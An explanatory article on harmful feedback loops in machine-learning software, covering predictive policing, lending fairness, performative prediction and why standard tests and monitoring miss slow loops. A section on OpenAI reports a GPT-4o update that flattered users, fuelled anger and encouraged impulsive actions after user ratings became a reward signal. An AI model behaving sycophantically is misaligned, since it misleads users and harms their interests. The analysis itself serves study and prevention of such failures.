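# Finding and diagnosing harmful feedback loops in machine-learning software, and why standard software checks miss them

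## What a feedback loop in machine-learning software is

Machine-learning software makes predictions from patterns in past data. Lenders use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will return within weeks, and police departments to estimate where officers will find crime. People act on these predictions, and their actions can change what the software later has to predict. For example, an applicant whom a bank turns down may end up with a worse credit record, and a district with more patrols will have more arrests on file.

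A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions change its surroundings and those changes then affect the system through its inputs or training data. Biswas, She and Kang (2023) define it similarly in *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops*. They argue that software engineers have paid too little attention to these loops, and that the harm is hard to catch because it builds up gradually and may not show until the software has been used for a long time.

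### One turn of the loop

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the model, the decision maker and the environment. Developers fit the model to data; given a loan application, it might return a 0.8 probability of repayment. The decision maker turns that probability into an action, and can be a person, such as a loan officer, or a rule, such as one that approves everyone above 0.7. The model and decision maker together make up the system. The environment is the people, institutions and conditions outside the software that its decisions can change. The system receives only part of this environment as input. For example, a lender has an applicant's credit score but not all of their circumstances, so the score can change while the applicant's ability to repay stays the same.

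Suppose two police districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but last year's records show slightly more arrests in North, perhaps by chance. A model fitted to those records predicts more crime in North, so the police commander, who is the decision maker here, sends more officers there. They find and log crime, as they would have in South. South has fewer officers, so it produces fewer entries. When the developers next update the model with the latest counts, the recorded gap between the districts is wider than before. The commander now has what looks like stronger evidence for sending even more officers north, although the actual amount of crime in the two districts has remained equal.

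*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report. Only the discovered incidents depend on where the officers are. In the paper's mathematical model, police can keep returning to one district whatever the true crime rates, and residents' reports weaken this effect but don't remove it. The paper builds on work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in Oakland and found that its predictions moved far from the true rate of drug crime. Lum and Isaac used real police records but a synthetic population of drug users, so their result is evidence of how the program behaves on such records, not of what patrols in Oakland did.

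### Loops that grow, settle or swing

The patrol loop is self-reinforcing, meaning that it enlarges a change each time round. Other loops are self-correcting and counteract a change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app at the end of a concert. The app predicts that a side road is fastest, hundreds of drivers take it, and the road clogs, so the app's next prediction favours another road. Traffic may then spread out evenly or swing back and forth between the two roads.

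Engineers call self-reinforcing loops positive feedback and self-correcting loops negative feedback. Many people mistake these names for judgments about whether a loop is good or bad. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, cite a survey that calls a loop "negative" because it drives up reoffending. They also warn against reading too much into whether a loop is self-reinforcing or self-correcting. A self-reinforcing loop can level off, as when a police commander has no more officers to send, and a self-correcting loop can oscillate indefinitely. The loop gain is more informative. It is the factor by which a small change in today's prediction is multiplied when it returns in the next round. With a gain of 1.2, a change of 10 comes back as 12 and then as 14.4. With a gain of 0.5, it shrinks to 5 and then 2.5, and with a negative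 gain it reverses direction every round.

Many loops are harmless, and some are the reason the software exists. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, as intended. Hospitals use predictions of readmission in the same way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts this with a much worse case, in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies, which then counts as a correct prediction.

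Even a benign feedback loop can become harmful. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that when clinicians change their decisions on the advice of an imperfect model, they also change the distribution of outcomes in future data. Suppose a hospital retrains its readmission model on patients who stayed well because of follow-up care. The new model could rate similar patients as low risk, and the hospital might then stop their follow-up care.

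### When a loop is undesirable

So judging whether a loop is harmful requires knowing more than its shape. One also has to say who is harmed, over what period, and which requirement the outcome breaks. In the patrol example, people in North face stops and arrests that people in South escape, while people in South may go without patrols they could use, and either harm might take a year or more to become large. Biswas and colleagues, whose own example is a risk score that can leave patients in pain without opioids, expect that requirements will have to describe how a system changes over time rather than its state at one moment. Such a long-term requirement might state that the approval rates of two groups must stay within five percentage points of each other in every quarter for five years.

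Much of the research concerns fairness between groups, and two measures recur in it. Write A for a person's group, Ŷ for the prediction (1 if it is favourable, such as "will repay"), Y for what actually happens, and ε for a small tolerance. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive favourable predictions at nearly the same rate:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| < ε

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people whose actual outcome is good:

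|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)| < ε

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) defines such measures using the final decision instead of the model's prediction, Ŷ. This matters when a loan officer can overrule the model. The measures often conflict, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people apply from each group, 80 in group a and 50 in group b would repay, and the lender approves 60 from each. Demographic parity holds exactly. Now suppose all 60 people approved in group a would repay, and the 60 approved in group b include all 50 who would. The approval rates among people who would repay are then 75% in group a and 100% in group b, so equal opportunity fails by 25 percentage points.

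Later, ten borrowers in group b default and their credit scores fall, while nobody in group a defaults. She et al. describe a similar loop, in which a lender meets demographic parity on the day of release but breaks it later because scores in one group fall faster. Rejected applicants add to the effect when they apply elsewhere, since each credit check can lower their scores further. Both formulas describe a single date, so neither shows that this will happen. Equal opportunity is also harder to check in lending because the lender learns Y only for the people it approved.

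### Five routes back into the system

In the patrol loop, decisions affect the training data. Other loops work differently, and Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types according to what the decision changes.

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
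| Individual | What a person is really like | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | What the system measures about a person | A default lowers the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | An employer learns about the skills only of the candidates it hired |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes the borrower more likely to default |

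Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse, and Pagan and colleagues admit that the literature often blurs them. A student who studies harder because a college has published its admission rule is part of an individual loop, because the student has changed. If the student only drills for the entrance test, the loop is a feature loop, because only the measurement has changed. Better measurement can help repair a loop in which the score no longer reflects the person, but not one in which the data describe the person correctly and earlier decisions made the person worse off.

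Several types of loop can run at once, and lending can have all five. The type does not determine whether a loop's effect is good or bad. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends one item to two groups of users. In their sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled the users already there. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users in 10,000 steps. In their feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error nearly disappeared after 50,000 steps because each round added new, accurate information about what the users liked. Both results follow from rules the researchers chose, so they show what such loops can do, not how often real platforms behave this way. The five types cover the cases in the 24 papers the researchers reviewed, and the researchers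 expect others to subdivide these types.

Only the model loop requires retraining by definition, which means fitting the model again on newly collected data and deploying the result. An outcome loop closes only if the outcome is used again, most often as training data. Sampling, individual and feature loops can run through the inputs of a model that nobody updates. For example, a lender with a frozen model and a fixed cut-off rejects an applicant. The applicant tries three other banks, their credit checks lower the applicant's score, and the same model rejects the applicant again. Fybish and Susnjak describe feedback loops as changes to the input of future training cycles, and a team using that description could check its whole training process and still miss this loop.

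### Drift from inside and from outside

Engineers who run machine-learning software already watch for drift, which is change in the data over time. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides drift by its cause. Performative drift is change caused by the system's own predictions. Intrinsic drift is all other change, which would have happened without the system. An ageing population, for example, causes intrinsic drift in a hospital's data. Performative drift occurs if the hospital introduces a program that ranks patients by urgency and patients start arriving at different times because of it.

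Both can happen together, and an ordinary drift detector shows that the data have changed but not why. The cause matters because retraining is a sensible response to an ageing population, but in the patrol example it carries the distortion into the next round.

A narrower term, outcome performativity, covers cases in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as when a high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which helps cause the default. The urgency ranking need not do this, because it can change who arrives and when without changing the relation between symptoms and illness.

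### From bank runs to performative prediction

The idea is much older than the software. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described an imaginary bank, sound in 1932, that fails because depositors hear it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. His main subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions for breaking strikes, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little work except strikebreaking. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the believer can cite what happened as proof. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction prevents itself from coming true.

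*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that brings about its own truth, where at least some of the people involved mistake the result for a fact that was there all along. Retraining a model on arrest records routinely repeats this mistake, because it treats arrests that the model's predictions helped cause as if they were independent of those predictions.

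Software engineers took up the problem in 2015, when *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, listed feedback loops among the long-term problems caused by building such systems quickly. Sculley and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to distinguish direct loops, in which a model influences the choice of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. In one of their examples of a hidden loop, two investment companies' trading models react to each other's purchases, and no one at either company would find the loop by reading that company's own code. They added that all loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when a team rarely updates its model.

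Merton had contrasted his bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no forecast can alter. The standard theory of learning from data assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, which predictions cannot alter either. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2020) instead lets the distribution depend on which model is in use. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences that do something by being said, such as "I promise". The paper mainly studies when repeated retraining reaches a stable point, meaning a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it already fits the data that result from its use. Stability does not guarantee that the model is fair or that it is the most accurate one available.

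Many papers followed. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works in a survey dated the last week of 2025 and concluded that practitioners still had no simple way to assess how strong and how serious the effect is in a given case. A few weeks later, Kehrenberg and colleagues sorted the methods by how much information each requires about the environment's response. Most of this research starts with a system that the researchers already know is performative, but Gower-Winter and colleagues noted that an engineer with a running system usually does not know whether there is a loop.

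## Why standard tests and monitoring miss slow feedback

Most teams check machine-learning software before and after release. They measure accuracy on unseen data, compare each new version with the last, test for unfairness, try the new version on a small share of users, and monitor the incoming data and the error rate. Biswas and colleagues argue that most techniques for testing and verifying software examine "the system as it is", while the harm from a feedback loop comes from how the system and its environment change together.

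The paper describes the environment by a state s, which each decision d turns into a new state s′ = T(s, d). An ordinary test holds s fixed and checks whether d is acceptable. A feedback loop produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, which can end in a harmful state even if each step is acceptable. The paper argues for a position and reports no experiments. Its argument applies to some checks more than others because each check relies on a different assumption about the environment.

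### Checks on a fixed model

Developers usually set aside part of their data before fitting a model and then measure accuracy on that held-out part. The score predicts later performance only if later cases resemble the held-out ones and the recorded outcomes do not depend on the model. The patrol loop breaks both conditions. Suppose North accounts for 52% of recorded arrests in the first year and 80% after several rounds of retraining. A model that always predicts that the next recorded arrest will be in North would go from 52% to 80% accuracy on held-out records. The model would appear to be improving, even though actual crime has stayed equal in the two districts and the records have become worse evidence of it.

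A regression test reruns a stored set of cases on each new release to check whether anything that used to work has broken. A lender might keep 10,000 old applications for this purpose. The test passes as long as the new version treats those applications as before. This is a good way to find programming errors, but it leaves out the part of the feedback loop in which the lender's decisions affect what applicants do next, such as defaulting, trying another bank or giving up applying.

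Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every permitted input. A team could prove, for example, that changing only an applicant's group never changes the lender's decision. Suppose the model approves everyone with a credit score of at least 650, and that 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, a and b, reach that score. Over the next two years, defaults and repeated credit checks push 12 of the 60 in group b below 650. The lender now approves 60% of group a and 48% of group b. The proof is still valid because it concerns the model, and only the applicants have changed. If the team retrains the model, they need a new proof.

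Fairness tests on a sample of applicants have the same weakness, although a team can repeat them on new applicants. Whether repeating them helps depends on what the team compares the new results with. Biswas and colleagues call for "dynamic tolerance limits", which limit how a measure may develop over time. The need for these limits is clearest when a team repeats its test every week.

### The moving baseline

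Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by 5 percentage points, and a self-reinforcing loop widens that gap by 1% of its current size each week, so that it grows to 5.05 points in the first week. The lender retrains its model weekly and accepts a new version if the gap is at most 2% larger than under last week's version. Every new version passes, because the gap is always only 1% larger than the week before. After 52 weeks, the gap has grown to 5 × 1.01⁵² ≈ 8.4 points, about 68% larger than at the start.

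If the gap grows by a fraction g each round and the tolerance is τ, every version passes as long as g is below τ, but over n rounds the gap grows by a factor of (1 + g)ⁿ. A weekly tolerance of 2% therefore allows the gap to grow by a factor of up to 1.02⁵² ≈ 2.8 in a year. With daily releases and the same tolerance, the gap could grow by a factor of more than a thousand in a year.

Comparing every version with the first one the team released would catch the growing gap, but random variation delays the alarm. Without that variation, a 2% limit would raise an alarm in the second week, since 1.01² is slightly more than 1.02. With 10,000 applicants a week in each group and approval rates near 50%, chance alone typically moves the gap by about one percentage point from one week to the next, twenty times the loop's first weekly step. No weekly comparison could reliably detect a step that small.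 A limit of 7 points, two above the starting value, would avoid most false alarms, but the gap would not cross it until about week 34.

Comparing against a fixed baseline catches this loop, but about eight months late. The comparison also picks up every other change since release, such as a recession that hit one group harder. The alarm will sound for that too, and the team will not know which cause it has found.

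### A/B tests that end too early

An A/B test randomly assigns people to the current version (the control group) or the new one (the treatment group) and compares the results. An outside cause such as a recession affects both groups alike, so it should not create a difference between them. The comparison still relies on two assumptions, that the effect during the test resembles the effect later on and that one person's result does not depend on which version other people receive.

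The more familiar problem is that tests are too short to measure slow effects fully. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Tests on these platforms typically last between 3 days and 3 months. The companies care about results over quarters and years, but they find it infeasible to run most tests that long, so they extrapolate. According to the participants, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users can take around a month to reach half its final size. If such an effect follows a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures 1 − 2^(−1/2), or about 29%, of the final effect.

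An effect that changes direction over time is worse than one that is too small at first, which may still lead to the right decision. Sigerson and colleagues collected several examples of such reversals. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that demote low-quality posts such as clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts displayed to them, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. When the search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse, users first put more effort into refining their queries and then gradually came back less often, so a team that counted queries for only a week could have mistaken the damage for an improvement.

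The workshop participants nevertheless regarded such reversals as rare, and thought that published work exaggerates them because they make interesting reading. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft reported that it found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. These results are good evidence that short tests usually show the correct direction of a single product change's effect on business measures.

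This evidence is weaker for slow feedback. Two months is short for a loop that takes years, and Sigerson and colleagues say that few platforms have many long experiments to check the short ones against. Effects can also keep growing without changing direction. Pandora, a music service, varied the amount of advertising and found that effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. The workshop also left out methods for measuring the combined effect of many changes, and a team that retrains a system every week makes many changes to it.

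### A/B tests with shared training data

The second assumption fails when both versions learn from the same data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. A platform that tests two recommendation algorithms normally pools all users' clicks and trains both algorithms on them. The clicks that result from one algorithm's recommendations can then improve or worsen the other algorithm.

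A simplified version of their model shows what goes missing. Let β₀ and β₁ be the results the old and new algorithms would achieve before any learning from other users. Let γ₀ and γ₁ be the value, for later recommendations, of the data that each algorithm generates, and let W measure how much users' recommendations depend on other users' data. If the data are equally useful to both algorithms, the true effect of moving everyone to the new algorithm is

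(β₁ − β₀) + W(γ₁ − γ₀)

In a test with pooled data, both groups receive recommendations based on the same mixture of data. The second term is then the same for both groups and cancels, leaving only β₁ − β₀. The canceled term is the effect that works through training data, which in this case is the feedback loop. Suppose the new algorithm immediately attracts 2 more clicks per user, but it generates such narrow data that recommendations get worse and each user later makes 5 fewer clicks. The true effect is a loss of 3 clicks per user, but the test shows a gain of 2.

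Brennan and colleagues looked for the bias on a commercial recommender system with millions of users. The platform had tested an algorithm that recommended more recently published content, assigning whole countries to it with a 25% treatment share, while control countries kept the old algorithm. If data leaked between the groups, control countries whose users liked the same content as users in treated countries should also have started to consume more recent content. They did, and the increase was larger where the overlap was larger. Among treated countries there was almost no such relation, so the leak ran mainly from treated to control countries. The researchers caution that comparing each country before and during the test is not fully rigorous evidence. Countries with similar tastes might have moved towards recent content together for some other reason.

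They used a simulation to estimate the size of the error. One hundred artificial users chose among items over 100 periods, with ten new items arriving in each period, and the researchers compared four algorithms in pairs. Two were standard methods, one recommending items similar to a user's earlier choices and the other recommending items chosen by similar users. The third recommended items at random, and the fourth had perfect information about each user's tastes. The simulation also let the researchers run each algorithm alone to measure its true result. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The error usually shrank as the tested algorithm received a larger share of users, which suggests that it had been benefiting from the other algorithm's data.

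A wrong number does not always lead to a wrong choice. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out when it does for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and learn only about the option they chose. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. After a few unlucky results, it can settle on a bad option and stay there, so when it runs alone its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A more careful algorithm occasionally tries the other options, and its losses can grow as slowly as log T.

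When the greedy and careful algorithms share data, the greedy one learns from the careful one's trials without incurring the losses from them. Li and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's expected losses then stay below a constant, while the careful algorithm still incurs losses from its trials. The A/B test therefore ranks the greedy algorithm first, although it would do much worse if the company gave it to everyone. The researchers confirmed this reversal in 10,000 simulated runs with two options that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time. When an algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, the test still ranks the better one first, at least for the main families of algorithms they analysed.

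The greedy rule is like a police commander's rule of always sending officers to the district with the most recorded arrests. In a test with shared records, the commander would look good as long as colleagues following another plan kept patrolling other districts and adding to those records.

A small test can also mislead because the rest of the environment has not yet reacted to the change. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), by two employees of the games platform Roblox, defines this bias as the effect measured when only some users have the new version, minus the effect once everyone has it and the system has settled. One of its examples is a new format for thumbnails, the small preview images in a feed. Tests before launch found no significant effect in either of two phases, but analyses after launch found an improvement both times.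 Changes to the ranking formula also did better after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators redesigned their images once the format was widely used, and that content suited to the format was then shown more. They give no effect sizes and call these explanations plausible rather than established.

The tests at Roblox missed a benefit, but they could miss a harm in the same way. If a new ranking rewards exaggerated thumbnails, creators have little reason to make them while only 1% of viewers see the ranking, but a strong reason once all viewers do.

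### Repairs for shared data, and their costs

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the two versions apart during a test.

| Design | How it separates the versions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Each version learns only from its own users | Each model has less data and may perform worse |
| Separate users and items | Each version also gets its own part of the catalogue | Less data and fewer items to recommend |
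| Clusters | Whole countries or groups of similar users get one version | Less precise results, and some leakage between clusters |
| Weighted training | Each model learns from all the data, with more weight on cases typical of its own group | Two models to train, plus a third to calculate the weights |
| Switching over time | Everyone gets one version, then everyone gets the other | Effects carry over between periods, and seasons interfere |

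Brennan and colleagues simulated the first three designs, and all of them reduced the bias. In the settings they report in most detail, separating both users and items reduced it most, and clusters reduced it least. But clusters avoided a new error in the opposite direction, which the other two designs can introduce by leaving the models with too little data.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) introduces weighted training. An additional model estimates the probability that each recorded case came from the treatment group. To train the treatment model, each case is weighted by this probability divided by the treatment group's share of users. If half the users are in the treatment group and 60% of a certain kind of video's appearances occur there, every appearance of that kind of video gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the treatment model and 0.4/0.5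 = 0.8 for the control model. When the probabilities are accurate, each model trains on data distributed as if its own algorithm had produced all of it.

Si simulated 100 tests on a video platform, each comparing two ranking formulas across 1.28 million users, and measured the error in the estimated effect on the proportion of short videos. The average error was 0.018 with the ordinary method of pooling data, 0.011 when the platform stopped retraining during the test, −0.003 with separate data, and 0.002 with weighted training. Estimates with separate data also varied almost four times as much from test to test as those with weighted training. When only 20% of users received the new formula, as is common early in a test, separate data did slightly worse than pooled data, with an average error of −0.019 compared with 0.017.

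These repairs also produced false positives when Si compared a formula with itself. A test at the usual 5% threshold should report a difference between two identical formulas in about 5% of cases. On the same measure, pooled data did so in 4% of tests, weighted training in 45% and separate data in 94%. The usual calculation of statistical error misses much of the variation that arises when two models learn from different data. A team that adopts one of these repairs would avoid much of the bias, but it would see effects that do not exist unless it also changed its statistics.

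These designs also don't make the test longer, so a two-week test with perfectly separate data still doesn't directly measure what happens in the second year.

### Drift detectors and accuracy dashboards

After release, teams often monitor for changes with a drift detector, which compares recent data with a reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. If the reference is last month's data, the detector has the moving-baseline problem: the reference changes along with the data, so the detector can miss a slow loop. A detector with a fixed reference can detect a slow loop, but a standard alarm doesn't show whether the model itself caused the drift, which is called performative drift. Some newer detectors try to separate performative drift from drift with outside causes.

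Even a fixed reference may stop helping if the team renews it after each retraining. Suppose the commander has sent every available officer to North. The share of arrests recorded there stays at its maximum, the model predicts it correctly, and retraining changes nothing. A detector with a recent reference then raises no alarm because the data have stopped changing, although they are as distorted as they will ever be. Biswas and colleagues add that machine-learning research on changing data has looked almost exclusively at accuracy, so it could also have missed a loss of safety or fairness.

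Accuracy dashboards have a different weakness, which is that the system's own decisions affect which outcomes get recorded. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender each year, of whom 810 would repay. In the first year the lender approves 600 people and 570 repay, so the dashboard shows that 95% of approvals were correct. Of the 400 people it rejected, 240 would have repaid, but the lender has no record of this. After retraining its model, the lender approves only 500 people, of whom 485 repay. The dashboard figure rises to 97%, even though the lender has now rejected 325 people who would have repaid and the share of all its decisions that were correct has fallen from 73% to 66%.

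The choice of measure can have the same effect even when the data are complete. NarxCare, software used in the United States, scores patients' risk of opioid overdose, based partly on how many doctors and pharmacies they have visited. Biswas and colleagues describe a loop in which a doctor gives a patient too little pain relief because of the score, the patient tries other doctors, and these visits raise the score further. They point out that people judge the tool by whether overdose deaths fall. Deaths could fall while patients with cancer or chronic pain go untreated, and a chart of overdose deaths would not show that harm.

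### Two cases at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later published which checks the update had passed, which companies seldom do for faulty systems.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests on stored examples generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers, who talk at length with each new version, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague warning, and later called this the wrong decision. The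 rollout began on 24 April, staff saw the problem by the end of the following weekend, and OpenAI began fully restoring the old version on 28 April.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to raise. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also used the same kind of ratings, among other measures. The tests therefore partly measured whether users gave high ratings to behaviour that user ratings had just helped to train, so a favourable result added little independent evidence.

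It is less clear whether this was a feedback loop. ChatGPT's answers influence users' ratings, and the ratings influence the next version, so a loop was possible. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI also admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how users' interactions change over time. But both accounts concern a single update, and neither contains evidence that sycophancy grew over several rounds of rating and retraining. A badly balanced reward can produce it in one round. The case is strong evidence that several checks can miss the same problem, but weak evidence about slow feedback, since the failure became obvious in days.

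OpenAI announced changes including a test for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for interested users, and a rule that behaviour problems can block a release even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that fits the pattern of slow feedback, in which the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff measured this only because users had complained about the model's overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. The level did not seem alarming, and staff did not follow up until GPT-5.4 showed a larger increase several months later.

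The staff then traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal for this personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit also spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain creature words, the model uses those words more often, and developers train later models on some of its answers. The staff found many answers with creature words in the training data of GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause.

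Here the model's output did return as training data, and the habit continued after the personality that started it was gone. OpenAI does not say how much of the growth came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself. A 175% rise after one release is easy to see once someone counts, so the moving baseline was not the problem. The team had no set limit for deciding when a harmless oddity required action. Goblins do little damage, but the same process could spread a more serious habit that is harder to count than a single word.

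### What long holdouts and staged release can catch

Teams can adapt ordinary methods to find some slow loops. For example, they can keep a random group of users on the old version, or without a certain feature, for months or years, as Facebook did in its two-year comparison. Such a holdout group works well for finding loops that run through a single person. If recommendations gradually change what people want, users who receive them will increasingly differ from those who don't, while outside events affect both groups. Sigerson and colleagues counted at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more, and they conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

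A holdout group requires the company to maintain an old version and leaves some people without an improvement for a long time. Facebook's group had less protection from clickbait for two years. In a hospital or a bank, withholding something that seems to work would be much harder to justify. A holdout group is also still subject to symbiosis bias. If its model learns from everyone's data, a loop that runs through the shared data will change the results of both groups, and the difference between them will understate the loop's effect.

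Staged release, in which a company raises the share of users on the new version step by step, can expose some of these shared loops. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage at 50% and checking whether the measured effect changes as the share grows. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average result over all users, which should improve as more of them receive a version that looked better in the A/B comparison. If the average falls, the new version's apparent advantage may have depended on data from the old version. Companies already release software in stages, so this check adds little work beyond the time each stage takes. But the proof covers only certain bandit algorithms, and in a real product the average might fall because the season changed between stages. A six-week release will also miss a loop that takes a year to develop.

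Using whole regions as test groups, and keeping them apart for a long time, can reveal more loops, including those that run through shared data or through the reactions of creators and shops, provided that these stay within the region. The results are less precise because there are fewer units to compare. In a rough calculation by Brennan and colleagues, the statistical error grows with the square root of the number of users per cluster, so a test on 10,000 users in 100 equal clusters has about ten times the error of one that assigns the same users individually.

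Even this design is hard to apply to the patrol loop. A city has few districts, and they share one police force, so keeping one district on the old plan would change the patrols in all the others.

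## Mapping the loop and stating what must not happen over time

For each of these checks, someone must decide beforehand what to measure and for how long. A team can work that out before it has code to test by drawing the path along which a decision could return to the system. Biswas et al. proposed a five-part model for such drawings, and She et al., from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, refined it.

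### The five parts

Besides the model M, the decision maker D, the environment's state s and the transition function T, there is a projection function P, which determines which part of the state the system observes. One round then consists of four steps:

x = P(s), o = M(x), d = D(o), s′ = T(s, d)

The system observes x, the model M turns it into an output o, the decision maker chooses d, and the environment moves to a new state s′, from which the next round starts. T and P are partly random in this formulation, because two people may react differently to the same decision. M can stay fixed or change through retraining.

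A loop closes only if a change that T makes to the state also changes the data that P outputs. A decision can badly hurt people without closing a loop if the harm never appears in that data. The projection function P therefore deserves as much attention as the model.

### Filling in the parts for NarxCare

Both papers use NarxCare as an example. US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, turns a patient's entries in these databases into scores that doctors and pharmacists see. Bamboo Health reports in its *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare.

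| Part | In NarxCare |
|---|---|
| Model M | The formulas that turn a patient's record into scores |
| Decision maker D | Doctors and pharmacists, and the rules of their state and employer |
| State s | Patients' pain, addictions, medicines and access to doctors |
| Transition T | What patients do after a full, reduced or refused prescription |
| Projection P | The controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed |

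Biswas and colleagues describe a loop in which an undertreated patient visits other doctors, those visits raise the score, and the higher score makes the next doctor more likely to refuse. This loop can easily start, since they report that people's metabolic rates differ by a factor of up to 17.

The maker's documents differ from this account in several details. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes two kinds of score. The three Narx Scores, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, are fixed-weight averages of the dose, the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlap. The Overdose Risk Score is the machine-learning part. It comes from a logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how likely an outcome is from a weighted sum of inputs. Its ten inputs include past medication for opioid addiction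 (30% of the weight), male gender (16%) and the number of pharmacies (10%), but not the number of prescribers. *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial, describes an older version that did count prescribers and was built from overdose deaths in Ohio in 2014.

Seeing extra doctors therefore raises the Narx Scores directly, but raises the current Overdose Risk Score only indirectly, through extra pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions. The diagram by Biswas and colleagues also includes crime, insurance claims and payment method as inputs, but Bamboo Health denies using any of these.

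The manual's example tables let us estimate the strength of one link. Suppose a patient has had one doctor and one pharmacy for two years, then adds two of each within two months while the total dose stays the same. The prescriber component of the narcotic score rises from 11 to 31 on a scale of 0 to 99, and the pharmacy component rises from 16 to 42. Each component has a weight of one eighth, so together they add nearly 6 points to the first two digits of the score, or nearly 60 on the displayed scale of 0 to 999. If the patient goes back to one doctor and one pharmacy, the increase shrinks to 2 points once the extra prescriptions are more than six months old, and it disappears after two years.

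The databases record only drugs that a pharmacy has dispensed, so a visit to a doctor who refuses to prescribe leaves no entry. The loop therefore needs at least one later doctor who agrees to prescribe, which adds another prescriber to the record the next doctor sees. If every doctor refuses, the patient's Narx Scores fall as the old prescriptions age, and the patient looks safer on the screen whether or not the pain has improved.

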